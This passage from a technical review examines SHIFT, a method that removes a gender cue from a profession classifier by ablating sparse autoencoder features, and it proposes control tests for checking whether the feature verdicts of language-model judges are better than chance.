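Marks and colleagues also used the labels in the balanced set, instead of a judge, to choose the 55 of the 67 Pythia features that contributed most to gender accuracy. Ablating these gave a profession accuracy of 88.5 per cent, the same as ablating the 55 features they had judged irrelevant. They concluded that their judgments were "highly informative".

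The two selections had to overlap heavily. Each left out only 12 of the 67 features, so they shared at least $67 - 12 - 12 = 43$ of their 55. A random choice of 55 would share about 45 with the judges' choice on average. For Gemma, each selection left out 3 of 46 features, so the two shared at least 40 of their 43. Selections that overlap this much may well give similar accuracy even if the verdicts are poor.

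A judge could also outperform the selection based on labels. The judges could choose any number of features, but the label-based selection had to contain exactly 55, a number that came from the judges' verdicts. If only 45 features carried gender, the method would still have ablated ten more, which could include useful occupation features.

This might explain why the judges' selection had the better worst-group accuracy for Pythia, 76.0 per cent against 62.9. However, the 62.9 is inconsistent with the other figures in its row. A profession accuracy of 88.5 and a gender accuracy of 54.3 imply an average of 84.2 per cent across the two groups of conflicting biographies. Even if one of those groups scored 100, the other would score 68.4, which is the lowest score any group could have. If the four groups were equal in size, as the paper describes, the 62.9 must come from a different run or sample,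 or be a mistake. For Gemma, the label-based selection had the better worst-group accuracy, so the judges had no consistent advantage.

A random choice of 55 from the same 67 features would be a fairer comparison than the random ablation in the table. If the features in that ablation had come from the list of 67, they would have included at least 43 that the judges rejected, and ablating them would almost certainly have changed the scores. The researchers must have drawn them from the full dictionaries, where most features have little to do with the classifier. This control therefore shows that it matters which features reach the judge, but it doesn't test the effect of the judge's verdicts.

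Neither Marks and colleagues nor the later replications and benchmarks based on SHIFT report the fairer control. They also don't report the result of ablating all 67 features, as would happen if a judge answered "irrelevant" every time.

The judges might well beat a random choice. Ablating 55 features at random would, on average, remove about ten of the 12 that the judges kept. It would also have an 88 per cent chance of sparing at least one of the ten features from the embedding dictionary, which turn out to be especially important. But no one has run this control, so although the verdicts were good enough for this repair, the results don't show how much better than chance they were.

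### Ten features that were easy to judge

The critics who considered the nurse-or-professor task too simple tested how much those ten embedding features contributed. They first ablated only those ten, then only the other 45.

| Features ablated | Profession accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten from the embedding dictionary | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| The other 45 | 84% | 58.5% |
| All 55 | 88.5% | 76.0% |

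*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* reports nearly the same profession accuracies: 86 per cent for the embedding alone, 84 per cent for the later layers, and 88 per cent for both.

Judging these ten features takes little more than reading word lists, so most of this repair needed hardly any interpretation. Once the ten were gone, ablating the other 45 raised profession accuracy by only about three points, even though ablating the 45 alone raised it by 22. The two groups evidently carry much of the same information, which makes sense because the later layers compute from the embedding. A mistake about one of the 45 could therefore have gone unnoticed.

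The critics also tried a method that uses neither features nor a judge. They deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and trained a classifier on layer 1 of the model. Its accuracy was 93.7 per cent overall and 89.2 per cent for the worst group, about as good as SHIFT with refitting. On layer 4, which SHIFT had used, the same method reached 86.5 per cent overall.

The critics say these results count against the dataset and don't show that SHIFT is a bad method. Inspecting features can also reveal a cue that nobody had noticed, whereas deleting words requires knowing the cue already. One reply to the critics accepts their main point and raises a further concern, that SHIFT may have worked here only because it amounted to deleting gendered words, in which case it could fail wherever deleting words fails. The reply suggests testing SHIFT on Amazon reviews, where the classifier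 should identify the type of product and ignore whether the review is positive. People express approval in so many ways that no short list of words would cover them, and the judge would also have harder features to assess.

### Replacing the judge with labels

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* turned SHIFT into a score for comparing dictionaries:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

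$A_{\text{base}}$ is the accuracy of the biased classifier, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy after ablation, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained on the correct labels. A score of 0 means that ablation did not improve accuracy, and 1 means that it raised accuracy to $A_{\text{oracle}}$. By this formula, SHIFT's repair of the Pythia classifier scores 0.86 before refitting.

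The researchers calculated each dictionary's score with and without the language-model judge, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.81 across dictionaries. This is useful for choosing a dictionary, but it is little evidence that the verdicts are correct. The correlation would also be high if the judge lowered every dictionary's score by the same amount, or if it made mistakes equally often in all of them.

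One result suggested that the judge was useful. The paper's second test checks whether ablation harms classifiers for other classes, and an untrained dictionary did fairly well on it without the judge. About 9,000 of that dictionary's features were active at a time, far too many to describe the text meaningfully. Scores with and without the judge began to correlate only after training had made the dictionary sparser.

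A few months later, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a collection of tests for dictionaries, dropped the judge. Their version trains a second classifier to predict gender and ranks each feature by the size of

$$(u_g \cdot v_i)\,(\bar f_i^{\,\text{women}} - \bar f_i^{\,\text{men}})$$

Here $u_g$ contains the gender classifier's weights, $v_i$ is the feature's direction, and the second bracket is the difference in the feature's average strength between women's and men's biographies. A feature ranks highly if its strength differs by gender and its direction affects the gender classifier. The test then ablates a fixed number of the highest-ranked features, usually 20 in the main results.

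Karvonen and colleagues say that both people and a language model had confirmed that features chosen this way were interpretable and matched the intended concepts. They therefore dropped the judge, which avoided its cost and possible biases. This is reasonable for a benchmark, which comes with gender labels. A team using SHIFT may not have such labels, or may not know that gender is the cue, and in either case the ranking can't replace the judge. The formula also can't distinguish a feature for "she" from a feature for maternity care that differs by gender for work-related reasons.

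*Decoding Dark Matter* also used labels instead of human verdicts, and tried ablating from 1 to 200 features. Its results for a general-purpose dictionary are identical to those that Marks and colleagues obtained with human verdicts, so it probably reused them. If so, its comparison of general and specialised dictionaries also compares two ways of choosing features, and we can't tell how much of any difference comes from the dictionary.

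### The 2026 audit

The score without a judge has since proved unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran it five times on the same Gemma dictionary, changing only the random seed. With ten features ablated, the average score was 0.174, and two dictionaries tested once each would have to differ by at least 0.031 for the difference to be distinguishable from seed noise. With 500 features ablated, that minimum rose to 0.086.

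Chanin then trained four dictionaries on 1.5 billion tokens each and tested them during training. The scores fell as training went on when 500 features were ablated, and they fell for two of the four dictionaries when ten were ablated. Taken literally, these results would mean that training made these dictionaries worse.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* found that scores improved during training, but this may be compatible with Chanin's result. Its dictionaries trained on only 200 million tokens and reached 85 per cent of their final score within the first 20 million. Chanin measured the trend only after the first 100 million tokens, so scores may rise quickly at first and then decline.

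The most serious problem appeared in artificial data built from 16,384 known features. Because the features were known, Chanin could directly measure how well a dictionary had recovered them and compare this with its score. The table gives the rank correlation between the two measures across 35 trained dictionaries. A correlation of 1 would mean that the score ranked the dictionaries in the right order, and −1 would mean that it ranked them in reverse.

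| Features ablated | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 |
| 50 | −0.31 |
| 100 | −0.15 |
| 500 | −0.64 |

Even with ten features ablated, a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. In variants of the artificial data, the correlation for ten features ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, although Chanin tested only five trained dictionaries on each variant. In a separate check on Gemma, the score did distinguish the original dictionary, which scored 0.21, from one with shuffled directions and one with random weights, which both scored about zero. Chanin advises researchers not to use the score.

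One likely cause is that the test ablates a fixed number of features. A perfect dictionary might represent the cue with a single feature, so ablating ten would also remove nine unrelated ones. A worse dictionary might spread the cue over all ten, so the ablation would do less unrelated damage. The 55 features that Marks and colleagues chose using labels may have had a similar problem.

The audit weakens the case for dropping the judge. A correlation of 0.81 between two versions of a score can't validate either if both have the same fault. The main comparison in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* also started from the top 50 features, where Chanin found a negative correlation for the version without a judge but didn't test the version with one. A good judge might reduce the problem by keeping surplus features that a fixed quota would ablate. Marks and colleagues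 measured the improvement in SHIFT's own classifiers directly on biographies, without using the score, so that improvement is not in doubt.

### Features that carry both the cue and the task

No verdict is entirely right for a feature that carries both gender and occupation. Suppose that a feature for maternity care raises the classifier's score for "nurse" by these average amounts (the figures are invented):

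| | Nurses | Professors |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Men | 1.2 | 0.0 |

Occupation accounts for 1.2 of the difference between female nurses and male professors, and gender for the other 0.8. The ambiguous set contains only those two groups, so the team would see the total difference of 2.0 but couldn't tell how much came from each.

The team has four main options:

- **Ablate the feature.** This removes both parts, and costs little if other features carry plenty of evidence about occupation, as they do in most biographies.
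- **Keep it.** This preserves the evidence about occupation but leaves women with an extra 0.8 towards "nurse".
- **Scale it down.** At half strength, the feature contributes 0.6 for occupation and 0.4 for gender. The proportions don't change, so this helps only if other features can make up the lost evidence. The team also needs labelled data to choose the right strength.
- **Ablate it and refit.** The classifier can then rely more on other occupation features. But if a missed cue remains, refitting on the ambiguous set may increase its weight too.

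For the nurse-or-professor task, ablating and refitting is probably the best choice, as long as the team has first looked for missed cues. In a medical model where few features carry the relevant information, keeping the feature at reduced strength may be safer.

A mixture can also arise from the way a dictionary learns. Karvonen and colleagues describe feature absorption, which Chanin and others studied in 2024. It occurs when one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal". A dictionary with a feature for each would have to use both whenever a text mentioned a pig. Training favours using fewer features, so the dictionary may instead learn one feature for pigs and another for mammals other than pigs. The exceptions can be arbitrary: a feature for words starting with S might be active on 95 per cent of them and miss the rest because other features have absorbed that information.

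In a biography, "matron" implies both a nurse and, traditionally, a woman. A dictionary might have one feature for "matron" that carries some of the gender information, and another for female-related words that is inactive on "matron". A sensible judge would keep the "matron" feature as a nursing term and ablate the female-words feature, but some of the gender cue would remain. The page for the female-words feature might show nothing unusual, since top-activating examples don't include words that fail to activate the feature. The judge could find such words by entering a list of female-related words and checking which ones leave the feature inactive.

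Feature splitting, in which the dictionary divides one concept among several features, causes a different problem. For example, one feature may represent "she" in hospital passages and another "she" in academic ones. Ablating only one leaves the others in place, and some may have effects too small to pass SHIFT's threshold, so no judge sees them. Karvonen and colleagues point out that zeroing features removes a concept's influence completely only if researchers have found all the features that represent it. If gender accuracy stays well above 50 per cent after a set of apparently good verdicts, the team should search below the threshold for features similar to the ones it ablated.

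Larger dictionaries don't necessarily help. Karvonen and colleagues compared a series of Gemma dictionaries with about 16,000 to a million features and found that features in the larger ones were easier to describe but showed more absorption. Judges could therefore become more confident about individual features but find it harder to remove a cue completely.

A verdict on a feature may also not hold for the matching feature in a retrained dictionary. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained several dictionaries on the same layer of an image model, changing only the random seed, and paired the features whose directions matched best. Li ablated each feature and its partner separately. The two ablations changed the model's output in nearly the same way for 12 to 70 per cent of pairs, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. No pair passed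 this test when Li shuffled the partners or used a dictionary with random directions.

These were image features, so the percentages may differ for text. But two features can have the same direction and still be active on different inputs, so a team that retrains its dictionary shouldn't copy a verdict to the feature with the most similar direction without testing it.

### A sequence of tests

A team can learn more about its verdicts from four tests than from a single accuracy figure.

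| Test | What it can detect | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating random features from the judges' list | Verdicts that are no better than chance | Which verdicts are wrong |
| Ablating agreed and disputed features separately | Whether the disputes affect the classifier | Mistakes that all the judges share |
| Swapping the cue in the text | Missed cues that depend on the swapped words | Unknown cues and most wrong removals |
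| Using a small labelled set | The combined effect of both kinds of error | Cues that still match the label in that set |

**Random removal.** The team draws at least 99 random selections from the list the judges saw, each with as many features as the judges rejected. If the judges' selection gives a better result than all 99, the probability of that by chance is 1 in 100. In a harder version for SHIFT, the team would ablate the ten embedding features every time and choose the other 45 at random from the remaining 57. This would test the verdicts that required more interpretation. The team should also ablate the whole list to check that keeping some features was worthwhile.

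To score these runs, the team needs either the labelled set or the swapped texts. Accuracy on the ambiguous set is no use, because a classifier that relies entirely on gender can classify every biography in it correctly.

The team ablates the features that every judge rejected, then the disputed ones, then both groups together. It needs all three results because the groups may carry the same information. In the SHIFT replication, the 45 later features seemed very important when ablated alone, but almost unnecessary once the embedding features were gone. If ablating the disputed features changes nothing, whether or not the rejected features are also ablated, the team can leave those disputes unresolved for this classifier. If the effect is large, someone should examine the features again.

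The team should also ablate the features that everyone kept, which ought to reduce the evidence about occupation. This still won't expose every shared mistake. If all the judges mistook the invented "she" feature for a nursing feature, they would all keep it, and in the ambiguous set its effect would look like evidence about occupation.

**Swapping the cue.** The team makes a copy $x_j'$ of each biography $x_j$, changing pronouns, names, titles and family words but not the description of the person's work. It then calculates the average change in the classifier's score $s$, before and after ablation:

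$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left|s(x_j) - s(x_j')\right|$$

A large $D$ after ablation means the classifier still depends on the swapped words. The features whose strengths differ most between the two versions are the first to judge again. Van Aken and colleagues used similar changes to find out how mentions of gender and ethnicity affected medical predictions. The test doesn't need biographies of male nurses or female professors, so a team can run it on the ambiguous set.

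A low $D$ doesn't show that a repair is good, since a classifier that gave every biography the same score would also have a $D$ of zero. The team should make a second set of copies, replacing words like "ward" and "RN" with "lecture hall" and "PhD", and check that the score still changes. It should also compare the repair with deleting the words on its list, because deletion worked well for Bias in Bios. Neither method will find cues that the team forgot to list, such as the name of a women's college.

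Even a small labelled set of male nurses and female professors lets the team roughly estimate accuracy where occupation and gender conflict. With 50 male nurses, an accuracy of 76 per cent has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 64 to 88 per cent. With 200, the interval narrows to about 70 to 82 per cent.

The pattern of errors helps identify the cause. If the classifier mislabels male nurses much more often than female nurses, and female professors more often than male professors, it probably still uses gender. If it mislabels nurses of both genders equally often, the judges may have removed useful nursing features, or the threshold may have moved. The team can check the threshold first, since that requires no new verdicts.

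The team can detect the classifier's reliance on a cue only if the labelled set separates that cue from the label. If every professor's biography in the set comes from a university website, the team won't know whether the classifier relies on the page layout. And if the team uses these biographies to change its verdicts, it needs different ones for the final measurement.
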